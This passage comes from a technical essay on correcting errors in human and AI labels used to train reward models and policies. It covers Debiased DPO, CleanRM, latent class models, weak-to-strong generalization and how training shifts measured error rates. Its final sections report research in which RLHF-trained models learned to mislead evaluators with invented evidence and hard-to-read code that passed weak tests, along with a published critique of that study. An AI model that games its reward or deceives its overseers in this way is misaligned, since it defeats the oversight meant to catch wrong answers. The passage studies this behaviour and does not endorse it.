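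Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared PPI and DSL on four collections of text, with labels from four models. Each analysis was a logistic regression with four features. On average, both methods came closer to the result from full expert labeling than a regression on the available expert labels alone did, and DSL came closer than PPI. But on a collection of misinformation articles, DSL did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers couldn't find the cause, but they suspect the instability that large weights often produce. They also never used fewer than 200 expert labels, because below that the methods became unstable, even with only five coefficients to estimate.

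### Debiased DPO

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same idea to policy training. Their Debiased DPO uses the direct preference optimization loss, with human preferences as the truth and preferences from a model as the cheap labels. The loss is

average loss on all pairs with synthetic labels + average over human-labeled pairs of (loss with human label − loss with synthetic label)

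Because the loss is linear in the label, training amounts to ordinary DPO with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps its synthetic one. A pair with a human label gets

synthetic label + (all pairs / human-labeled pairs) × (human label − synthetic label)

In the main experiments, a quarter of the pairs had human labels, so the multiplier was 4. If a pair's synthetic and human labels agree, its label stays the same. If the synthetic label is 0 and the human label is 1, the pair gets a label of 4, and if the synthetic label is 1 and the human label is 0, it gets −3.

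The method assumes that the human-labeled pairs are a random sample and that the model making the synthetic labels was not trained on them. In Pham and colleagues' proof, the error in the synthetic labels appears only multiplied by the error in the sampling probabilities, so that term is zero if the developer knows those probabilities.

They tested it on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Each training set had 5,000 pairs of images, 1,250 with human preferences and 3,750 with preferences from Qwen, a vision-language model. Qwen agreed with people on about 80 percent of pairs. They also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. The table gives the average PickScore, a model's estimate of how much people would like the images.

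| Labels and method | SD 1.5, FiFA data | SDXL, FiFA data | SD 1.5, HPDv2 data | SDXL, HPDv2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, Debiased DPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 CLIP, Debiased DPO | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |

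The best evidence for the method is the SDXL result on the FiFA data. Qwen's labels brought the score almost to the level of full human labeling, while CLIP's labels, which are little better than chance, left it the same as with the 1,250 human labels alone. The theory predicts this difference. The smaller model's results, in the first column, are harder to explain because CLIP's labels helped as much as Qwen's did. When the researchers flipped a random 20 percent of the human labels and used those as the cheap source, the score was 21.72, slightly below the score with 1,250 human labels alone. Some of the smaller model's gain must therefore come from something other than the information in the synthetic labels. On the HPDv2 data, even quadrupling the human labels made almost no difference, so a correction had little to recover.

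With about 1,200 human labels, increasing the number of synthetic labels from 3,800 to 98,800 didn't improve the score, which stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The example with 100,000 answers suggests that this is because additional untrusted labels soon stop adding precision, which is then limited by the number of trusted labels.

A developer could use Debiased DPO with ordinary human preferences as the labels to correct and reference labels as the truth. The multiplier would be a concern, since 400 checks on 100,000 items would make it 250. If supervisors were wrong on 84 of the 400, those 84 items would get labels of 250 or −249. A large network can memorize 84 items, and because their labels are above 1 or below 0, it can keep lowering its loss on them indefinitely, as with the backward correction. Keeping the multiplier at 4 would take 25,000 reference labels.

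### CleanRM

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead models the errors. It works with verdicts on single answers and trains two networks in turn.

The error network estimates the error rates f(x) and m(x) for each answer, and the Rogan–Gladen formula uses them to convert the human label into a recovered label. The trusted labels in this design belong to other answers, so the method matches noisy answers to trusted ones using optimal transport, which pairs two collections of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between a noisy answer and a trusted one is larger if the recovered label of the first differs from the trusted label of the second, or if a language model represents their texts differently. Training adjusts the error rates to reduce the total mismatch, so that the recovered labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers.

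The reward model then trains on the noisy answers with the backward correction, using the estimated rates for each one.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average if the error rates are right and f(x) + m(x) is below 1 for every answer, where f(x) is the chance that supervisors approve a bad answer and m(x) is the chance that they reject a good one. This condition excludes answers on which supervisors do worse than chance. They also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but only by assuming that the recovered labels match the trusted ones separately among truly good and truly bad answers. The data can't establish this, because different error rates can produce the same approval rate. For example, if supervisors approve 55 percent of some kind of answer and 40 percent of similar trusted answers are good, the data fit both f = 0.25 with m = 0 and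 f = 0.35 with m = 0.15.

The reward model doesn't depend on which pair is right, because both turn an approval rate of 55 percent into 40 percent good. But the 40 percent came from the trusted labels, so the correction can only be as detailed as those labels allow. If only eight similar answers have trusted labels, the corrected rate will have an error of many percentage points, like any other estimate from eight checks.

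The experiments used three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated answers, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues rated for harm. The researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, treated these as true, and set aside 5 percent as the trusted set (fewer than 1,900 answers for HelpSteer). They then flipped some of the remaining labels, with probabilities that depended on a reward model's prediction for each answer. The table shows R² on unaltered test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

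| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Same error rate for every answer | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 rival methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates for each answer accounts for most of the improvement. The backward correction also did better than the forward one on every dataset (0.343 to 0.232 on HelpSteer, for example), although Patrini and colleagues had found the opposite on images and film reviews. Several competing methods had lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more trusted labels leveled off at about 60 percent of the trusted set, or 3 percent of the data.

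The better reward model also led to safer responses from the policies trained on it. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 20 steps against reward models fitted to the PKU-SafeRLHF data, then had an AI judge mark its responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. On one standard set of attacks, the judge marked 66.5 percent of responses as safe with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9 percent with the best competing method and 79.4 percent with CleanRM.

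The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the trusted 5 percent, so we can't tell how much the noisy labels contributed. In the example with 100,000 answers, they helped only about as much as 150 extra checks would have. The artificial errors also followed a reward model's predictions, which a similar network should learn easily. If supervisors' real errors follow features that the error network misses, its estimated rates will be wrong, and nothing later in the method corrects them. A developer with a randomly chosen trusted set could guard against this by using CleanRM's estimates as the prediction g in DSL, where mistakes in g reduce precision but don't cause bias.

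## When the reference labels are also wrong

A validation sample corrects human labels only to the extent that its reference labels are right. If nobody can judge an output reliably, the experts who supply those labels will make some of the same mistakes as ordinary raters, and comparing the two groups will understate the raters' error. Nutrition researchers worked with this problem for years before they could measure it.

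### Diet questionnaires and diet recalls

Many large nutrition studies rely on a food frequency questionnaire, which asks how often a person usually eats each food on a list. To correct for its errors, investigators also give a smaller group a more detailed instrument, such as a 24-hour recall, in which an interviewer asks about everything the person ate the day before. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, call this kind of reference an "alloyed gold standard", meaning the best practical instrument, with some known error. They point out that anyone who chooses a reference instrument implicitly assumes that it is unbiased.

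Questionnaires and recalls are both self-reports. A person who forgets snacks, or would rather not mention them, will probably leave them out of both. The damage shows up in the attenuation factor, the fraction of the true slope that survives in a regression on the questionnaire:

attenuation factor = Cov(questionnaire, true intake) / Var(questionnaire)

An investigator who uses the recall in place of true intake gets

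attenuation factor + Cov(questionnaire, recall error) / Var(questionnaire)

If the recall's errors are random, the second term is zero and the recall works as well as the true values would. Underreporting shared by the questionnaire and the recall makes the term positive. Suppose the true factor is 0.2 and shared errors add another 0.2. A true relative risk of 2 then appears in the questionnaire data as 2^0.2, or 1.15. The investigator takes the factor to be 0.4 and corrects the relative risk to 2^(0.2/0.4), or 1.41, instead of 2.

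To detect this, researchers needed a measure that doesn't depend on what people say they ate. *Evaluating the Measurement Error Structure of Self-Report Dietary Assessment Instruments*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, describes recovery biomarkers, which are biological products that track intake directly and differ little with a person's metabolism. Only a few are known. One is doubly labeled water, which contains rare isotopes. The rate at which the body loses them shows how much energy a person burns. Another is the nitrogen in urine, which reflects protein intake.

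*Structure of dietary measurement error* (Kipnis, Subar and colleagues, 2003) reported the results of OPEN (Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition), a study that collected a questionnaire, 24-hour recalls and both biomarkers from 484 healthy volunteers in Maryland. Judging by the biomarkers, a true relative risk of 2 for protein or energy would appear as 1.1 or less on the questionnaire, an attenuation factor of at most about 0.14. For protein adjusted for total energy intake, it would appear as about 1.3, a factor of about 0.38. An investigator who used the recalls as the reference would have underestimated the true attenuation by up to 60 percent.

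An earlier analysis, *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment*, suggested that attenuation could be 51 percent greater than the standard approach implied, and that studies would need to be 2.3 times larger. The two figures agree, because required sample size grows with the square of the attenuation and 1.51² is 2.28.

### Experts who share the raters' mistakes

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are good. Ordinary raters approve 800 and experts approve 750, because some wrong answers are persuasive enough to fool both groups.

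| Kind of answer | Number | Raters approve | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Bad, fools nobody | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, fools raters only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bad, fools both | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 750 |

A validation study that treats the experts as right finds that the raters' approval rate is 5 points too high, when the true bias is 20 points. It also finds that raters approve 50 of the 250 answers that experts reject, which puts f at 0.20. Raters actually approve 200 of the 400 bad answers, so the true f is 0.50. Every correction from a random validation sample then gives an estimate of 75 percent, whether the developer subtracts the average error or uses the error rates. With 400 expert checks, the 95 percent interval runs from about 73 to 77 percent, far above the true value of 60 percent. A reward model trained on the corrected labels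 would still learn that the 150 most persuasive wrong answers are good.

Independent mistakes by the experts would also do harm. If the experts approved the same number of bad answers, but regardless of which ones the raters had approved, the corrected share would still be 75 percent. The measured f would be right, at 0.50, but the study would report that raters wrongly reject 10 percent of good answers when they reject none. Unlike in the diet case, the experts' mistakes don't cancel, because a mistaken verdict on a bad answer can only be an approval.

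Raters and experts disagree on 20 percent of answers if their mistakes are independent, but on only 5 percent if their mistakes are shared, so the two cases look different in the data.

### Latent class models

One way out is to give up the reference and treat every labeler as fallible, as in the earlier method of estimating error rates from three labels per item. In the standard version, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, the true label is a latent class, meaning a category that nobody observes, and each labeler has their own f and m. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that the labels are independent given the truth. With three labelers, the probability that all of them approve is then

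(share good) × (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃) + (share bad) × f₁f₂f₃

and each of the other seven patterns of approval and rejection has a similar formula. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add to one, so they supply seven independent facts. There are also seven unknowns, namely three values of f, three of m, and the share of good answers. The equations determine all seven as long as no labeler's J is zero and the analyst can tell which class is the good one.

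Under conditional independence, the truth is the only reason why two labelers would agree more often than chance. The model therefore counts all such agreement as accuracy. To see what shared errors do, add a third labeler to the raters and experts above, one who isn't fooled by persuasive answers but makes random mistakes on 20 percent of everything. Solving the seven equations gives these estimates:

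| | True f | Estimated f | True m | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third labeler | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The model estimates that the experts make no mistakes and that 75 percent of answers are good, as the validation study did. It also counts extra mistakes against the third labeler for rejecting wrong answers that the other two approved. The model fits the data perfectly, and three labelers provide no leftover data that could contradict it.

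Adding a fourth labeler would make the model testable, because four verdicts give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, leaving six to test it. If the fourth labeler resembles the third, both will approve 52 percent of the answers that experts approve, while the solution above predicts 46 percent. This gap shows that some labelers share errors, but not which labelers. The raters and experts may be fooled by the same answers, or the experts may be right and the third and fourth labelers may share a prejudice against certain good answers. Both explanations fit all 15 frequencies exactly, but the first implies that 60 percent of the answers are good and the second implies 75 percent.

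Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests are often dependent because they measure the same biomarker or all work better on severe cases, and that analysts need to know which tests are dependent to allow for this. The independence assumption can hold. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors among several ways of reading one gene variant. But different laboratory methods are less likely to fail on the same sample than two people are to be misled by the same argument.

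Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that could share errors, and the fifth was a bacterial culture that didn't share them. Wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimated error rates. Treating the culture as perfect led to estimates of the blood tests' specificity (1 − f) that were at least 10 percent too low. The researchers accounted for shared errors by giving each patient in the model a hidden trait, such as disease severity, that shifts the accuracy of all four blood tests together. Since this reduced precision only slightly, they recommend it even when it is unclear whether errors are shared.

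However, their models assumed that the culture's errors were unrelated to those of the blood tests. Labeling would need an equivalent source of verdicts, one whose errors are unrelated to people's errors. If errors may depend on one another in any way, every share of good answers from 0 to 100 percent fits every possible set of verdicts, because the labelers might respond identically to good and bad answers. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows this for panels of AI judges. Assuming that good answers get at least as many approvals as bad ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equal numbers. Under these conditions, any method that reports a single interval with a valid 95 percent guarantee must return the whole range from 0 to 100 percent at least 90 percent of the time.

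### Three imperfect labels and the features of the item

The newest of these methods relaxes Dawid and Skene's assumption. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume that three or more labels are independent given the true label *and* the observed features of the item. For example, labelers may all make more errors on long texts, if the analyst records text length. Error rates can differ between labelers and between items.

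The method first estimates each labeler's f and m for each kind of item, using a latent class model. It then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict, which gives M = (label − f) / J. On average, M is 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. With three labelers, the combined value is

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

For a good answer, the combined value averages 1 + 1 + 1 − 2, or 1. The analyst uses products so that a mistake about one labeler's error rates cancels out. If wrong rates make M₁ average 1.2 on good answers, the total is 1.2 + 1.2 + 1 − 2.4, which is still 1. On bad answers the total still averages zero, because every term contains M₂ or M₃, which average zero. The analyst then uses the combined value in place of the true label in a regression.

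The averages of these products are right only if the labelers' errors are independent, so shared errors do more harm here than in a simple correction. For the raters, experts and third labeler above, the combined value would average 0.6 on bad answers instead of 0, even with the true error rates. The estimated share of good answers would then be 84 percent, which is further from the true 60 percent than the raw approval rate of 80 percent.

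The method works well when the assumption holds. Egami and Shin simulated labels with independent errors for 12,973 political advertisements and estimated how much more positive the tone was on Facebook than on television. Their method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94.8 percent of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote of the three best labels contained it only 1.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 labels raised that to 53.8 percent.

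Egami and Shin also tested the method on real labels from three language models, which judged whether 1,412 complaints by Chinese citizens accused officials of wrongdoing. Expert labels gave a regression coefficient of −1.04. Labels from a single model gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39, depending on the model, and the combined method gave −0.84. Over repeated resampling, the combined method's intervals contained the expert figure 86 percent of the time, which is much better than the 15 to 57 percent for single models but below the intended 95 percent. The shortfall may come from errors the models share. Two of the three were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and Egami and Shin advise against treating labels from one model family as independent. They suggest putting such labels in one group and using at least three groups in total. A developer might try raters, experts and AI judges as the three groups,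 but judges trained on human preferences could have learned the same weaknesses as the raters.

Recording features doesn't solve the problem of persuasive wrong answers either. The method identifies which of its two classes is the good one by assuming that some chosen labeler approves good answers more often than bad ones for every kind of item. Suppose 40 percent of the answers on a hard topic are good, and labelers approve 30 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones. The method will treat the class with the higher approval rate as the good one and report that 60 percent of the answers are good.

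A few trusted labels can fix this kind of reversal. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a latent class model to repeated AI verdicts with correlated errors, and treats human labels as the truth. Human labels for a tenth of the items cut the error in the estimated share from 12.2 to 2.7 points where J was positive, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points where it was zero or negative. The paper acknowledges that these gains are overstated, because the labeled items were chosen to match the true shares of the two classes, which nobody would know in practice.

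Another approach is to model the shared errors directly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores of several AI judges as a mixture of true quality and other shared factors, such as a bias toward long answers. On 12 public benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing ways of combining judges. By default, the method assumes that the factor explaining the most shared variation is quality. That is reasonable if the judges respond mostly to quality, but if they respond more strongly to length, the method will use length as its measure of quality. The judges must also differ in how much weight they give quality relative to length. If they all use the same relative weights, their scores contain only the weighted sum, and no analysis can separate the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small set of human-rated answers as a safeguard, but this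 again requires people who can rate them.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

When a model knows more than its supervisors, its own knowledge is another source of information about the truth. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this in 2023, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. A small model trained on true labels plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels new questions, with mistakes, and researchers train a much larger model on those labels. They then compare the large model with a copy trained on true labels:

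performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

The student often does better than its teacher, because training brings out the student's existing knowledge more easily than it teaches the student to imitate the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency with a confidence loss, which replaces each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's current answer.

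Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show that this method needn't approach the right answer as data accumulates, so it isn't a correction in the statistical sense. They assume that the strong model has learned a set of skills or concepts and produces the right outputs under each, but applies them in the wrong proportions for the new task. The weak labels reflect the right proportions but contain errors. Training on a combination of the two generally leaves a bias that more data can't remove. For example, if one source puts the share of good answers 10 points too high and the other 20 points too high, every weighted average is between 10 and 20 points too high. If the biases had opposite signs, some weighted average would be exactly right, but finding it would require knowing both biases.

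Somerstep and colleagues also conclude that label refinement does not converge on the truth. In refinement, the strong model sees some weak labels as examples and then writes new ones meant to be better. The errors in the weak labels leave the model partly unsure which concept applies, so some of its new labels come from the wrong concept. A third procedure does converge on the truth. It uses deconvolution, which works backward from a blend to its components, but it requires knowing the mathematical form of every component. They offer it as proof that existing methods can be improved, and say that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

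Two newer methods choose between the sources for each item instead of always blending them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the strong model is trained on its own answer. Otherwise it is trained on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter model as the student.

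| | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, all weak labels | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student, true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selection was best on all three, but recovered only 65, 15 and 35 percent of the gap. The confidence loss left the student less accurate than its teacher on the yes-or-no questions, as one would expect if the student was confident in wrong answers.

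Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, came much closer to the results of training on true labels. They trained a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's labels was correct, then kept only the highest-scoring labels. The general-knowledge figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| | OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
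|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 | 4.3 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 | 18.9 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 | 26.0 |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9 | 87.1 | 26.6 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.4 |

Filtering raised the first student's share of the possible gain from 12 to 96 percent. The other two columns are weaker evidence for filtering, because training on random weak labels already achieved 87 and 84 percent of the gain. In mathematics, only 69 percent of the labels the filter kept were correct, so the student must have learned despite many wrong ones.

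The method would need changes before it could filter human labels. Developers can't read a human supervisor's internal activations, so they would have to predict mistakes from other signs, such as response time or stated confidence. The weak teachers in these experiments also answer questions themselves, while human supervisors judge answers that a more capable model wrote. The teachers' mistakes therefore come from ignorance rather than from being misled by a persuasive argument.

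### Error rates from checkable tasks

Both selection methods need questions with known answers to train their classifiers. A developer can get these from mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer or an experiment can determine the answer. The developer can also use these tasks to measure human error rates, by hiding the answer, asking supervisors to judge the model's solution without running it, and comparing their verdicts with the truth. The reference labels are right in this case, but the error rates must be transportable to tasks that nobody can check.

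Suppose that supervisors have an f of 0.2 and an m of 0.1 on programming problems. On policy advice they approve 80 percent of answers, and the developer applies the same rates:

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.86

If supervisors approve all of the good advice and half of the bad, only 60 percent of the advice is good. The raw figure was 20 points too high, and the corrected figure is 26 points too high. Supervisors may well be better at finding faults in code than in advice, because they have learned what faults look like from years of seeing programs fail, but seldom find out whether their verdicts on advice were right.

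The selection experiments offer some evidence about how well a model of errors transfers to other data. Lang and colleagues trained their classifier separately on three question sets. With a stronger teacher than GPT-2, the student's accuracy on science questions was between 89.8 and 90.7 percent for all three, compared with 88.1 percent when it learned from all the weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their trust scores carried over to another benchmark with the same answer format, but got worse when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

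Even within one format, the scores ranked labels better than they estimated probabilities. On mathematics benchmarks that the network hadn't trained on, the average gap between a trust score and the actual accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with 3 on general knowledge. The ranking is enough for a filter, but a statistical correction needs more accurate probabilities than the scores provided in mathematics. All of the targets also had answer keys, which were needed to measure accuracy. A developer can test transport from easy checkable tasks to hard ones, but can only assume that it extends to tasks without an answer key.

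### Sensitivity analysis

If no source of information fixes the error rates, the developer can still report how the result depends on them. For the raters who approve 80 percent of answers, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives these shares of good answers:

| Assumed f | m = 0 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75% | 86% |
| 0.35 | 69% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.65 | 43% | 60% |

The range is wide, but a decision may not need an exact share. In the earlier example, supervisors approved 78 percent of confident answers and 62 percent of plain ones. Suppose the developer accepts that 70 percent of the plain answers are good and that supervisors wrongly reject 5 percent of good confident ones. The confident answers are better only if supervisors approve fewer than about 38 percent of the bad ones. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study passed roughly 91 percent of the factually wrong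 answers written in an assertive tone. That figure is imprecise and comes from a different task, but it is far enough above 38 percent that a developer should not train on the ranking from raw approval rates.

*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* compares a table of bias scenarios with a probabilistic version, using a 1970s study that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The original odds ratio was 2.75 (95 percent interval 1.66 to 4.55). The paper then supposes that an unmeasured factor is related to both coffee and cancer. Eight scenarios for that factor give odds ratios from 2.16 to 3.34, with intervals that together span 1.31 to 5.52. The probabilistic version draws 50,000 scenarios at random and gives an interval of 1.64 to 4.59, barely wider than the original, partly because the chosen distribution is centered on no association, so biases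 in each direction are equally likely and many are small. A developer who expects supervisors to be too lenient should choose a distribution that reflects this, or the interval will look more reassuring than it should.

The method can also cover correlations between errors. Agogo, van der Voet and colleagues (2016), in *A method for sensitivity analysis to assess the effects of measurement error*, studied fruit and vegetable intake and mortality among 46,758 European smokers without any internal validation data. They took a range of values for the questionnaires' accuracy from published studies and assumed a range of correlations between errors in reported diet and reported smoking. Correction made the association about four times stronger. Allowing for errors in reported smoking changed the corrected association little when the correlation was weak, but more when it was strong. *Using surrogate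 biomarkers to improve measurement error models in nutritional epidemiology* varies assumptions about the reference instruments, food diaries and vitamin C in the blood, and finds that these assumptions can greatly change the estimated attenuation. The labeling equivalent would be to vary the assumed number of wrong answers that fool both raters and experts.

Chen and colleagues offer a version that requires only minimum accuracies. If supervisors approve at least a fraction a of good answers and reject at least a fraction b of bad ones, and their approval rate is w, then

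(w + b − 1) / b ≤ share good ≤ w / a

With w = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the share is between 50 and 89 percent. These bounds hold no matter how the supervisors' errors depend on one another, but a and b must come from outside the labels. A panel of labelers can narrow the bounds if the analyst has a separate set of minimum accuracies for each member and records which member gave each verdict. When Chen and colleagues applied this to toxic comments with three AI judges, the bounds were roughly half as wide as those from counting votes.

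The corrected estimate depends most on the assumed error rates when the event is rare, such as an answer with a dangerous hidden flaw. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a labeler who catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will report nearly twice the true rate. About half of the flagged items will be harmless. To estimate a rate this low, a developer would have to know the false-flag rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and expert reference labels are unlikely to be that accurate.

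## How training changes the errors that were measured

Measured error rates can go out of date even when the reference labels used to estimate them are perfect. If a developer measures how often supervisors approve wrong answers and then trains the policy to produce answers they approve, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that supervisors miss. Epidemiologists seldom face this problem, because undercounting snacks in a questionnaire doesn't cause people to eat more snacks.

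### The same supervisors, a higher false-positive rate

Suppose 60 percent of a policy's answers are good, and supervisors reject a tenth of those. One wrong answer in ten is persuasive. Supervisors approve 60 percent of the persuasive wrong answers and 10 percent of the other wrong ones, so

f = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

After training, the policy is right no more often than before, but half of its wrong answers are persuasive:

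f = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The supervisors still treat each kind of answer exactly as they did before.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong and persuasive | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong, other | 360 | 200 |
| Approved | 600 | 680 |
| Estimated good, using f = 0.15 | 600 | 707 |

The approval rate has risen by 8 points although the true improvement is zero, and correcting the rise with the old error rates increases the estimated improvement to almost 11 points.

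The old f fails because it is an average over a particular mix of wrong answers. The separate rates for persuasive and other wrong answers are what epidemiologists call transportable, meaning they still apply when the mix changes, so a developer who knew both could recompute f for any mix. But the developer would have to recognize persuasive answers, and training may favor a kind that was previously too rare to notice. If that kind made up one in 1,000 wrong answers, a validation sample with 160 wrong answers would contain none of it 85 percent of the time.

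The size of the shift depends on τ, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If each answer's reward is its chance of approval, persuasive wrong answers earn 0.5 more reward than other wrong answers, so training multiplies the ratio of persuasive to other wrong answers by e^(0.5/τ). A τ of about 0.23 produces the shift in the table. At τ = 0.1, 94 percent of wrong answers would be persuasive and f would reach 0.57.

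In this model, f rises by the same amount whether or not the policy also becomes more accurate. When the policy can find good answers, training favors them over both kinds of wrong answer because they are approved most often. At τ = 0.1, more than 99 percent of answers would then be good, so a high f would do little harm. On questions the policy can't answer correctly, it can earn more reward only by making its wrong answers more persuasive.

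### Human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured f before and after training on two tasks with known answers. On QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program, and a full set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

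For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a third model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the programmers in a pilot study, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

Evaluators then judged answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

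| Task and reward | f before | f after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS, while accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. Less effort can't explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

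After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on those tests. On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and f rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, more than training itself, made the wrong answers harder to catch.

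### The dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to bugs. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward models weren't given the passage at all during policy training. When they reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward, the policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

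They then repeated that experiment with a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent to over 70 percent as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent.

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team, which maintains that the misleading behavior was unintended. The team says that truncation is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. It withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing passage, which makes it hard to accept the setup as an ordinary training run.

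The exact cause is still unclear. When Chandna and colleagues put the truncation back into their new setup, accuracy fell considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the instruction to reason first must therefore account for part of the difference. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where they estimate truncation affected about 30 percent of problem descriptions.

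The human error rates hold despite the critique, because evaluators did approve more of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever led the model to write them. But the critique does cast doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. A policy that can't see the passage, like the policy in the example that can't find good answers, can earn more reward only by arguing better. A model might be in the same position on questions beyond its ability.

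It is also unclear whether f would still rise in the corrected run, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The trained policy was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and those wrong answers could have been more persuasive than before, even though there were fewer of them.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

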